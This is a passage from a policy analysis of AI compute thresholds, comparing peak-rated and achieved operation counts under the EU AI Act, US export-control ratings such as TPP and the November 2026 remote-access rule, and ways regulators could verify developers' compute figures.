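A peak-rated threshold would also favour the wrong developers, because the most skilled could train the most powerful models unnoticed. Under a threshold of 10^25, a developer at 30% utilisation could apply up to 3 × 10^24 operations to a model without crossing it, and one at 60% could apply twice as many.

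Counting at peak rates multiplies a run's total by 1.7 at 60% utilisation and by five at 20%, so the overcounting that defenders might value as a safety margin is uneven. A regulator who wants a margin can lower the threshold instead, which affects every developer equally.

The choice also affects companies that modify other people's models. According to the Commission's FAQ, a company that fine-tunes an existing general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the original model took 6 × 10^24 operations at 40% utilisation, and the modification adds 1.2 × 10^24 through reinforcement learning at 15% utilisation. By achieved compute, the modification amounts to 20% of the original. By peak-rated compute, the modification counts as 8 × 10^24 operations and the original as 1.5 × 10^25, which makes the ratio 53%.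 A company that compared its own peak-rated count with the original developer's published achieved count would get 133%. The ratio is meaningful only if both counts use the same measure, and the published totals for well-known models are mostly achieved counts.

### How well the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared the Commission's two methods on 23 models from Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough information to use both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4, give or take 0.68, with an R² of 0.897. R² measures how closely one set of numbers follows another, with 1 being a perfect fit. They also cite earlier work in which the methods' estimates were within a factor of two of each other, even when researchers had to guess some inputs.

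This is reassuring for ranking models whose compute differs by factors of a hundred or a thousand, but less so near a threshold. If one method gives 8 × 10^24 and the other gives 1.4 times as much, or 1.12 × 10^25, the presumption applies only under the second. A provider that reports the higher figure when the lower one is true is off by 29% of the reported figure, which is within the Commission's margin, but one that reports the lower figure when the higher one is true is off by 40%, which is outside it.

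The study's main text favors the hardware-based estimate because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model, but its sample guidance recommends calculating both estimates and taking their harmonic mean, a type of average that is closer to the smaller number. With estimates of 7.5 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, the ordinary average is 1.03 × 10^25, but the harmonic mean is 9.5 × 10^24. Using the lower average is an odd choice for a threshold meant to catch risky models.

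Averaging also treats the two estimates as independent evidence, which they often are not. Engineers normally derive MFU from the operations each token requires, dividing by the hardware's peak rate. A provider that uses MFU as U in the hardware formula multiplies by that same peak and gets back its architecture-based estimate, so any mistake in the operations per token appears in both. For the job in which Pedersen and colleagues found a threefold overcount, the two methods would have given the same wrong total. The hardware formula can check the architecture-based estimate only if U comes from another source, such as sensors on the chip.

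For a developer with full records, the architecture-based count is the better primary method. It requires fewer inputs, it doesn't depend on which peak figure is chosen, and it can exclude recomputation or evaluation runs without estimating how much chip time they used.

### Objections

The most serious objection to an achieved count is that it depends on information from the developer, who has an interest in a low number. A peak-rated count needs fewer inputs, and a cloud company can confirm the number of chips and the hours. A claimed utilisation of 5% for pre-training would attract attention, but a developer at 55% could claim 40% without looking strange, and near the threshold that would be enough to bring the count below it. Penalties make such a claim riskier. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been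 able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Fines deter false claims only if audits can detect them. Achieved counts therefore need checking, and a regulator can use peak-rated figures for that without making them the legal test.

Confidentiality is a smaller problem. Developers often treat a model's size and how much data it was trained on as trade secrets, and the architecture-based method uses both. But the Commission lets providers choose their method, and the hardware formula requires neither. It does require utilisation, which Erben and colleagues consider less sensitive than architecture or data. In its April 2025 draft, the Commission asked for the notification to include only the estimated total, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider arrived at it. Anyone who knows a conventional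 model's total compute can still divide by its number of parameters to find roughly how many tokens it trained on. However, the notification goes to the Commission, not to competitors, and the Act already requires providers to hand over technical documentation on request.

Before training starts, the number of operations is usually easier to forecast than the peak-rated count, even though nobody has measured the utilisation yet. A developer can calculate the operations from the planned model size and number of training tokens. To forecast the peak-rated count, it also has to know how long the job will take, which depends on utilisation. In the example of the two companies, the planned total is 6 × 10^24 whatever the utilisation. If the second company had expected 40% utilisation and got 30%, its peak-rated count would have risen from 1.5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 during the run. The peak-rated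 count is easier to forecast only if the developer has booked the chips for a fixed period and will train for all of it.

Developers can estimate a training run's operations early enough to suit the AI Act, which gives providers two weeks to notify the Commission once they know that a model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers know the rough number of parameters and amount of data one to three months before training, and have a final configuration between a few days and two weeks before. They recommend notification at that final stage. New York's law also applies before a model reaches its threshold, since it covers developers who have started training and intend to use enough computing power to pass 10^26 operations. Reinforcement learning is harder to plan because the developer may not know how many attempts the model will need or how long they will be.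 The Commission's draft dealt with this by asking providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their totals after pre-training.

The last objection is that nobody agrees on which operations to include, so the precision of an achieved count is illusory. The disagreements are large. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data the developer discarded. It excludes publicly accessible synthetic data, failed experiments, safety evaluations and the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns. Erben and colleagues would exclude the generation of any synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models, although the recital includes it.

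In the annex's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. Suppose the same model generates the samples and learns from them, and all the samples are the same length. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on one takes six, so generation takes 100 × 2 = 200 units and training takes 10 × 6 = 60. The Commission's total is 260 units, more than four times the 60 that Erben and colleagues would count. That difference is larger than the usual gap between peak and achieved compute.

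But a peak-rated count would still require someone to decide whether the chip-hours spent generating samples belong to the model. Those hours would also make up a larger share of the total than in an achieved count, because chips usually run at lower utilisation when generating text than when training. An achieved count at least lets a developer list each stage separately, so a regulator can add or remove one without repeating the whole calculation. The definitions in California's and New York's laws don't mention synthetic data, so developers there have to decide whether the example comes to 60 units or 260.

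## Chip and data-centre thresholds: the argument for counting rated capacity

Rules on hardware usually apply before anyone has used it, so officials have no operations to count. They rely on ratings instead, as American export officials did for ordinary computers long before AI chips existed. People can still disagree about which rating to use, because one chip can have several.

### A cluster of 10^20 operations per second

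Executive Order 14110 told owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the duty covered machines in a single data centre, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a "theoretical maximum" capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

The words "theoretical maximum" mean that the order's threshold counts peak rather than achieved compute, so an owner could not escape the duty by showing that its jobs ran at 40% utilisation. But the order did not name a number format or set a minimum length for the numbers in a floating-point operation. An 8-bit multiplication therefore counted as much as a 64-bit one, and the number of H100s needed to reach the threshold depends on which format's rated speed one takes from the datasheet.

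| Rating used | Peak per H100 (TFLOP/s) | H100s needed for 10^20 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 989 | 101,000 |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 | 50,500 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 | 25,000 |

In September 2024 Elon Musk announced that his company xAI had switched on Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis. Its peak was 9.89 × 10^19 operations per second at the 16-bit rating, about 1% under the threshold, and nearly twice the threshold at the 8-bit rating.

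The same month, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed a permanent reporting rule. Companies would have had to report every quarter on large training runs and on clusters above 10^20 operations per second. The bureau raised the network-speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and specified that the theoretical maximum was "without sparsity". The sparsity wording ruled out the last row of the table but left the other two, so the status of Colossus was as unclear as before. The rule was still a proposal in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order that required it.

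The threshold was high, but a cluster of that size could quickly reach the order's separate threshold for models. At 10^20 operations per second, a run would reach 10^26 operations in 11.6 days at full utilisation, or 29 days at 40%. A government that heard only about finished models would have little time to react once such a cluster was running.

### Total processing performance

Export controls on chips use a more careful rating. The formula for total processing performance (TPP) is

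TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

where MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-adds per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because datasheets count each multiply-add as two operations. In practice, one can take the datasheet's figure in TFLOP/s and multiply it by the number of bits. For an H100,

16-bit: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

8-bit: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

The two formats give the same TPP, so the ambiguity that affected Colossus disappears. Where formats differ, the highest TPP counts. For chips that can skip zeros, the regulations use the dense figure. Mistakenly using the starred 3,958 would give a TPP of about 31,700, twice the correct value.

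The version of the chip still matters. The H100 plug-in card, at 756 TFLOP/s, has a TPP of about 12,100. AMD's MI355X comes to 40,000 in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit formats, but AMD also rates it at about 10 PFLOP/s for 6-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 60,000.

Since October 2023, the strictest controls have covered data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. They also cover chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of 5.92 or more. Without the density test, a buyer could avoid the limit by ordering many small, efficient chips instead.

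Because TPP is a single number per chip, officials can add it up over a shipment or a building. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide licensing scheme issued late in the Biden administration, used such totals repeatedly. One exception would have let exporters send a single buyer up to 26.9 million TPP of chips per calendar year, about 1,700 H100s. Another would have required exporters to file a customer's certificate with the government if the customer was receiving 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s. Neither figure depended on how heavily the buyer used the chips. The yearly allowance also reset each January, so a buyer could have accumulated 5,100 H100s in three years and used them all for one job. The government never enforced the scheme and has formally withdrawn it.

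### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The withdrawal came in a rule that extends TPP from the sale of chips to the renting of them. In 2009, and again in 2014, the bureau had taken the position that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in a third country. The aim now, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop such arrangements from circumventing the existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.)

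The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will give "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, a group that includes China. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. That is

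12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s,

or about 200 of AMD's MI355X.

This is less than a hundredth of the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110, which is 1.6 billion TPP at the 16-bit rating. It is still enough to train a model like DeepSeek-V3. That training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which 760 chips as fast as DeepSeek's would complete in 153 days.

The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre later takes on such a customer, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get one. The bureau decides applications case by case.

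TPP is a rate, so a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP doesn't account for how many hours the chips run, although the Bureau of Industry and Security's phrase "significant volumes of compute" suggests an amount. The table compares three hypothetical customers to show the difference this makes. Its last column assumes that the chips achieve 40% of their 16-bit peak whenever they are running.

| What the customer rents | TPP | Above 12 million? | Operations performed |
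|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s for one day | 15.8 million | Yes | 3.4 × 10^22 |
| 1,000 H100s for a year, idle 95% of the time | 15.8 million | Yes | 6.2 × 10^23 |
| 700 H100s for a year, always busy | 11.1 million | No | 8.7 × 10^24 |

Read literally, the threshold applies to the customer who rents for a day but not to the customer with 700 chips, who does 255 times as much arithmetic and could train a model not far below the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. Officials might well be lenient with a one-day rental when they review an application, but the customer would have to apply first, and few would wait for a licence to use a machine for a day.

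The idle case is harder to judge than it looks in the table. If the customer has reserved the 1,000 chips and can start a job at any moment, it clearly has access to all of them. But many customers never reserve chips. Suppose a company sends requests to a shared pool of 2,000 H100s and uses a tenth of the pool's time. One could say that it has access to 31.7 million TPP, because any chip may serve it, or to 3.2 million, its average share. Only the larger number is above the limit, and the smaller one is a measure of use.

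The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators would have 7,000 chips and 111 million TPP without exceeding the limit at any site. It could easily run a copy of a finished model at each site, though training one large model across all ten would be difficult. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the machines that serve the affected customers from the rest.

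The licence requirement does exclude one kind of use, commercial recommender systems, because the bureau sees no comparable security threat in them. These systems pick products for online shoppers or posts for social-media feeds. An operator that relies on this exclusion has to know what its customer is running, so the bureau expects operators to learn something about use, at least its purpose.

### How export controls rated earlier computers

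In the 1990s export officials rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second. Like TPP, CTP came from the design and not from a test, and it gave longer numbers more weight. The weight was

1/3 + word length ÷ 96,

which is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit and 1/2 for 16-bit. TPP's weighting is steeper, since a 16-bit operation counts for only a quarter of a 64-bit one. CTP also discounted additional processors. In a machine whose processors shared a memory, each one after the first counted at 75%, a rough allowance for the time they would lose in coordinating.

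The limits became outdated. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as powerful enough to fall under export controls. President Clinton raised the main limit from 28,000 to 85,000 million operations per second in January 2001, and President Bush raised it to 190,000 a year later. But raising the limits did not fix the formula, which suited the machines of around 1990. By the 2000s anyone could build a powerful computer by wiring together ordinary processors, and CTP distinguished poorly between specialised supercomputers and collections of mass-market parts.

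The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate such controls, agreed on a replacement in 2005, and the United States adopted it in 2006. Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) counts only floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = sum over all processors of (weight × peak rate).

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for others. Two machines that each peak at 10 trillion operations per second could therefore be rated 9 and 3.

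APP's weights work much like an assumed utilisation. Vector machines tended to get closer to their peak on large scientific problems, such as weapons simulation, so the formula gave them all the same higher weight, and officials did not have to measure each machine's utilisation. But a fixed weight describes a typical machine doing a typical job, and AI training is a different job. It mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which APP ignores, so a chip with little 64-bit hardware would get a very low rating even if its 16-bit performance were enormous. When the United States began to control AI chips in 2022, it needed a new rating, and it left the weights out.

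### Why rate the hardware at all

The argument for using ratings in rules of this kind has four steps.

1. The government wants to limit, or at least know, what someone could do with the hardware.
2. When a company sells a chip, nobody knows how efficiently the buyer will use it.
3. The owner can change that efficiency later without buying or moving anything.
4. An official can work out a rating from documents before the sale.

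If all four are right, the limit should refer to rated capacity.

The argument for counting rated capacity is clearest in export control, which aims to limit what chips could be used to do. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes its target as computing power at a level that "can be used" to train or run advanced models, and lists the uses that concern it, from weapons design to cyber-espionage. An army that holds a thousand H100s in reserve has this ability even if it has not used them yet. The AI Act instead regulates models, and an idle chip contributes nothing to a model.

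Utilisation is highly uncertain, and ran from under 14% to about 50% among the jobs described earlier. If a government capped each buyer at 10^17 achieved FLOP/s, a buyer that forecast 20% utilisation could import 506 H100s, and one that forecast 40% could import 253. Every buyer would therefore have a reason to forecast low utilisation, and nobody could prove the forecast wrong until the chips were already abroad. Chips also stay in use after their first job, and often pass to a new owner, so their utilisation could change later.

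Low utilisation can also rise later. The robotics team mentioned earlier raised its utilisation 2.5-fold by removing a debugging option. Even a manufacturer can lose control of a software limit on delivered speed. In 2021 Nvidia sold a gaming card, the RTX 3060, with software that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks the company mistakenly released a test driver that removed the restriction. A limit on the number of working arithmetic units is much harder to undo.

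The Bureau of Industry and Security's withdrawn framework is an example of the information officials can ask for. For some sales, the exporter had to state the chip's TPP and performance density, attach a datasheet or similar document, and give the combined TPP of the completed cluster. The exporter can supply all of this before the sale, although the cluster's total may still be a planned figure. The rating depends on the manufacturer's honesty about its design, but brochures are more likely to overstate speed than understate it, and the regulations treat the highest figure a manufacturer advertises as the true one.

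These steps make a strong case for counting the rated capacity of chips that are sold, because a sold chip has no end date and so there is no sensible number of hours to multiply by. They give less support to the November rule's treatment of rentals, since the operator needs a record of the hours rented to bill the customer.

The bureau could reasonably answer that an exporter needs the licence when it ships chips to the data centre, when the rental contracts may not exist yet, and that a customer can renew a one-day rental every morning. But this is a reason to add up successive rentals rather than ignore time altogether. A limit in TPP-hours would still count rated capacity, without requiring anyone's utilisation to be known, and would at least distinguish the customer who rents for a day from the two who rent for a year.

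### Chips designed to the limit

An obvious objection is that manufacturers will design chips to fall just below whatever rating the government picks. Nvidia has done so twice for the Chinese market.

The controls of October 2022 applied to a chip only if its peak rate multiplied by bit length was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia kept the peak rate the same and slowed the links, which turned the A100 into the A800 and the H100 into the H800. A year later the government dropped the condition on links and introduced a measure of performance density. Nvidia then made the H20, which has fast links and a much lower peak rate.

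| Chip | 16-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |

The H800's slower links did little to slow training. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s at 93% of the speed per chip that the later benchmark reached on H100s, even though the benchmark had newer software and favourable conditions. DeepSeek's engineers had to work around the slower links, but they then got nearly the speed that the controls were supposed to deny them. In this case, the weak part of the test was the condition on link speed rather than the one on peak arithmetic.

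Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just as closely under the limits. The 2023 controls include a milder category that starts at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 is 1.3% below that. The same category includes chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density is 3.2 or more. The H20's density is about 2.9 on a chip of 814 square millimetres. To stay under these limits, Nvidia had to cut peak performance to 85% below the H100's. If both chips ran at 40% utilisation, an H20 would deliver 59 TFLOP/s and an H100 396, so a developer would need almost seven times as many H20s to do the same pre-training in the same time. Designing to the limit is therefore evidence that the limit constrains the quantity it measures. A limit on achieved speed would be easier to satisfy, because the maker could meet it with poor software that the buyer could then replace.

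### Memory and networks

The more serious problem for TPP is that the H20 reads from memory 19% faster than the H100 (last column of the table), and TPP does not include memory at all.

This hardly matters for pre-training, which is mostly large matrix multiplication, but it matters a great deal when a model generates text. As explained earlier, each byte read from memory then supports about one operation per response, so the speed is roughly

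responses generated together × memory bandwidth,

up to the chip's peak. With 30 responses at a time, an H20 could do about 120 TFLOP/s and an H100 about 100. The H20 stays ahead until the group reaches about 44 responses, beyond which its low peak holds it back. (The sum leaves out the record of earlier text, which takes up more bandwidth and so favours the H20 further.) By TPP the H20 is worth less than a sixth of an H100, yet for this work it can be the faster chip. Reinforcement learning involves a great deal of text generation, so a rating that suited the training runs of 2022 describes those of 2026 less well.

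The government responded by adding another rating. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that exporting the H20 to China would require a licence, as would exporting any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. In January 2026 the bureau said it would consider sales to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is listed on the datasheet, as peak performance is, and an official can check it just as early. The objection therefore shows that one rating is too few, but it does not favour achieved compute. An achieved figure for the H20 would be low in pre-training and high in text generation, and an exporter would have to guess which use the customer intended.

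Networks are a similar problem for clusters. A hundred thousand chips on slow connections have the same combined peak as Colossus but could not train the same model in the same time. Executive Order 14110 dealt with this by counting only machines on a fast network, and network speed is also an equipment specification. A data centre's TPP total, however, is the same whether its 760 chips work on one model or on 760 small jobs. The November rule therefore treats some harmless customers as if they could train a large model, which is tolerable if those customers can get licences easily but otherwise a real drawback.

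### Shorter numbers and old thresholds

A chip has the same TPP in every number format as long as halving the bits doubles the speed, but chips don't always follow that pattern. Nvidia rates each chip in its GB300 systems at about 15 PFLOP/s for dense 4-bit arithmetic, six times the 2.5 PFLOP/s it gives for 16-bit. The TPP is therefore 60,000 at 4-bit and 40,000 at 16-bit. Because the highest value counts, 200 of these chips reach the November threshold, instead of the 300 needed at the 16-bit value, even if the customer never uses 4-bit numbers.

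The opposite error could be more serious. Multiplying by bit length assumes that a 4-bit operation is worth a quarter of a 16-bit one, but the European Commission counts them equally when it adds up a training run's compute. A chip with the H20's TPP of 2,368 that worked only in 4-bit format could perform 592 trillion operations per second, four times the H20's 16-bit rate and 60% of the H100's. If developers learn to train good models mostly in 4-bit arithmetic, TPP would greatly understate how useful such a chip is, much as APP did for AI chips.

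Regulators can correct the weights or move the limit, as they did for CTP, though judging by that history they will probably do it late. The November rule is still open to change, and the bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster singles out the 12,000,000 figure and the method of aggregation as subjects for industry to raise.

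## Verification and rules that combine both figures

Achieved compute is the best measure for training-run thresholds, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check because only the developer has full records of the operations. Regulators can demand better evidence or write rules that use rated capacity where the evidence is missing.

### What a cloud company can document

Cloud companies charge by the hour, so they already record which chips a customer had, for how long and on what kind of network. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 ways to monitor or restrict AI hardware, rates the use of these billing records as "currently deployable". They are enough to calculate a ceiling:

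most operations possible = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s.

The 2,000 accelerators in the first worked example ran for 90 days, or 4.32 million chip-hours. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, the ceiling is 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the run's peak-rated count. The cloud company can't tell whether the run performed 40% or 60% of that, but it can rule out anything higher. Sometimes that is all a regulator needs. It takes 2.78 million chip-hours at peak to perform 10^25 operations on these accelerators, so a customer who used fewer can't have crossed the EU threshold on that company's machines. (The peak has to be the one for the shortest number format the customer used, or it isn't a ceiling.)

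The ceiling covers everything the customer did, not just one training run. If the developer rented the cluster for a year and trained the model for 90 days of it, the developer would be billed for 17.5 million chip-hours and the ceiling would be 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Software can help separate training from other work. Ansari cites classifiers that identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using signals such as power draw and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who try to disguise their work.

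Erben and colleagues, in their Joint Research Centre study, suggest that cloud companies could estimate a customer's compute by multiplying the chips' combined peak by the available time and an assumed average utilisation. They call the result an upper bound, which is true only if the assumed utilisation is at least as high as the actual utilisation. If a company assumed 40% for a run that reached 55%, its estimate would be more than a quarter below the true total.

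Cloud records also have gaps. A developer that owns its data centre has no independent cloud company to report on it, and some cloud companies are close partners of the developers they would report on. A customer can also divide its work among several companies, each of which sees only its own part. Since about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, the EU would need help from other governments to get the records. Erben and colleagues therefore consider a voluntary scheme, in which developers ask their cloud company for records as proof of compliance. This would suit a developer whose ceiling is below the threshold, but it would do little about a developer with something to hide, because that developer wouldn't ask for the records.

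Outsiders can estimate a company's total computing capacity without access to anyone's records. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes how the group does this for OpenAI. Epoch AI converts each year's increase in the company's power capacity, in megawatts, into a number of chips, using the mix of chip models Nvidia sold that year and the power each one needs in a data centre. The result is an estimated upper limit for the whole company and does not show how efficiently any one job ran.

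### Checking the developer's own count

The developer holds the remaining inputs (utilisation, model size and the number of training tokens). Erben and colleagues list what a developer should be able to provide shortly before a large run: the cluster's specifications, the number format, the utilisation it expects from smaller trial runs, the size of the dataset, estimated failure rates, and the shortest and longest time the run might take. For a finished run, they would let developers report averages instead of a log for every chip. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so the individual logs would be unwieldy. But an auditor can't recalculate an average without the data behind it, so a regulator that accepts averages should still require developers to keep the logs.

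Erben and colleagues propose checking a declared total by comparing the developer's hardware-based and architecture-based estimates, which normally agree within a factor of two. They would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance.

This test can catch a developer who reports a small fraction of the real total in one estimate and forgets to adjust the other. It is of little use near a threshold. If the developer in the worked example reports 6.2 × 10^24 operations from its hardware, a second estimate would have to be below 6.2 × 10^23 or above 6.2 × 10^25 to count as evidence of non-compliance, and the higher figure is four times what the chips could have performed at peak. Even the normal tolerance of a factor of two allows anything from 3.1 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25, a range that includes the EU threshold.

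Both estimates also come from the same company, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing them would not reveal fraud if the developer falsified all the inputs consistently. They suggest that the regulator make its own estimate from the electricity the training used, which the AI Act already requires developers to document. That estimate would be a useful check on chip-hours but a poor one on utilisation, because chips can draw most of their rated power while doing less than a third of their rated arithmetic. Comparing similar runs by different developers might reveal unusually low utilisation claims, and protecting whistleblowers would help expose false claims that look normal.

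### Counting in GPU-hours: the Dean and Larsen proposal

A regulator could also avoid counting operations. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to publish how they divide their computing, measured in GPU-hours, between research, customers and other uses, so that governments or the companies themselves could later limit the share that goes into making models more capable.

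Each company would keep a database with an entry for every job, recording its GPU-hours, the type of chip, who started it and what model or data it used. The company would convert the hours into a common unit such as the H100-equivalent, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify them. The published report would include the ratios used to convert between chip types, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, an estimate of the error rate, and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as not improving capabilities.

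In their example, research that improves capabilities takes 64% of the company's compute, and customer use that feeds back into training takes another 2%. Serving other customers takes 19%, classifiers that look for misuse 4% and other research 4%. The last 7% is idle, which includes spare machines, downtime and new racks that haven't started work. It presumably doesn't include a chip assigned to a running job but waiting for data, since the job's log would record the full hour. A total in H100-equivalent hours is therefore close to a peak-rated count that excludes idle machines. One such hour allows at most 3.6 × 10^18 16-bit operations, and the disclosure wouldn't show how many of them the chip performed.

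The version of the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog roughly estimates that a 15% cap on capability work from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of runaway AI progress, by a year. If the cap were set in GPU-hours, a company that used better engineering to raise the utilisation of its research jobs from 25% to 50% could do twice as much arithmetic under the same cap. But the auditor would mostly have to check who used which chips and why, and wouldn't need anyone's MFU.

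The conversion ratios need as much attention as the hours. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) defined an H100-equivalent by processing performance and considered this a strong proxy for running models as well as training them. The proxy can fail for chips like Nvidia's H20, which has 15% of the H100's peak arithmetic performance but 119% of its memory bandwidth. Suppose a company used 10,000 H100s for research and 10,000 H20s to serve customers. Research would account for 87% of its compute if the ratio were based on arithmetic performance, and 46% if it were based on memory bandwidth. Publishing the ratios lets readers redo the calculation but doesn't settle which ratio is right.

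Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method would hold up in a real slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to misreport. Their main worries include computing done outside the company's own log and capability research that the company labels as something else. They argue that further measures could keep the error at around 6% even then. If that means six percentage points of a company's total compute, a company that reported being at the 15% cap might really be at 21%, which is 40% above it. That is a large error for a cap, but much smaller than the uncertainty about an unknown run's utilisation.

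The classification, which a training-run threshold does not use, may be harder to audit than the hours. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer to count harmless work as capability research rather than miss work that speeds up AI. They note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does, but they want to give companies a reason to spend their remaining compute on safety.

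### Anthropic's disclosure of September 2026

Anthropic had published similar figures two months earlier, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). The figures cover one week, July 13 to 20. About 6% of the compute for AI research and development went to safety research, or about 12% counting only research done by AI (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Anthropic considers these shares conservative because they leave out work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute for its safety classifiers.

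That account gives a percentage without specifying whether it is a share of chip-hours, operations or cost. The choice could matter a lot. Suppose safety research took 6% of the chip-hours but consisted mostly of running models, at 10% utilisation, while the rest of the research ran at 35%. Safety research would then account for less than 2% of the operations.

The percentages also depend on the denominator. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, whereas Dean and Larsen's example uses shares of all compute. Their 4% for research that doesn't improve capabilities is about 6% of the research total, so the two figures describe much the same allocation. Anthropic's IPO filing uses dollars instead. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, most of it for research and development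 and less than a third for serving customers. Dollars are the easiest of these units for a financial auditor to check, but a company with a cheap long-term contract gets more chip-hours per dollar than one that rents at short notice.

Anthropic says that comparing laboratories will require common methods and independent verification, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor the measurements from inside the company. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluator METR audited a related question. METR had extensive access and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to disclose the redactions. A compute audit would probably face similar redactions, since token counts and utilisation are also useful to competitors. The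 auditor could confirm that a run was below a threshold, but the public would have to trust the auditor without seeing the evidence.

### Four ways to use both figures in one rule

A regulator that can verify chip-hours fairly well, but utilisation only with the developer's help, can combine the two in several ways. Three runs on the 2,000-accelerator cluster show how these approaches differ. One is the original run from the first section, and the other two last longer, one with good software and one with bad.

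| Run | Days | Utilisation | Peak-rated count (FLOP) | Achieved count (FLOP) | Operations above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 40% | 1.56 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Efficient | 120 | 55% | 2.07 × 10^25 | 1.14 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Wasteful | 150 | 20% | 2.59 × 10^25 | 5.2 × 10^24 | No |

A rule meant to find models trained with more than 10^25 operations should cover the efficient run and exempt the others. With honest records, the four designs give these results:

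| Design | Original | Efficient | Wasteful | Who has to prove the operations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed default utilisation of 40% | Exempt | Exempt (missed) | Covered (wrongly) | Nobody |
| Peak-rated presumption that the developer can rebut | Exempt after rebuttal | Covered | Exempt after rebuttal | The developer |
| Filing based on capacity, duties based on operations | Files only | Files and has duties | Files only | The regulator, if it disputes the count |
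| Both figures reported, with the number format | Reports | Reports | Reports | Depends on the threshold used with it |

#### A fixed default

Under a fixed default, the regulator multiplies every peak-rated count by the same percentage. A default of 40% with a threshold of 10^25 is therefore equivalent to a peak-rated threshold of 2.5 × 10^25. At 40%, the efficient run comes to 8.3 × 10^24 and is exempt, while the wasteful run comes to 1.04 × 10^25 and is covered. A default of 60% would cover both. No single default could cover the efficient run and exempt the wasteful one, because the wasteful run has the larger peak-rated count.

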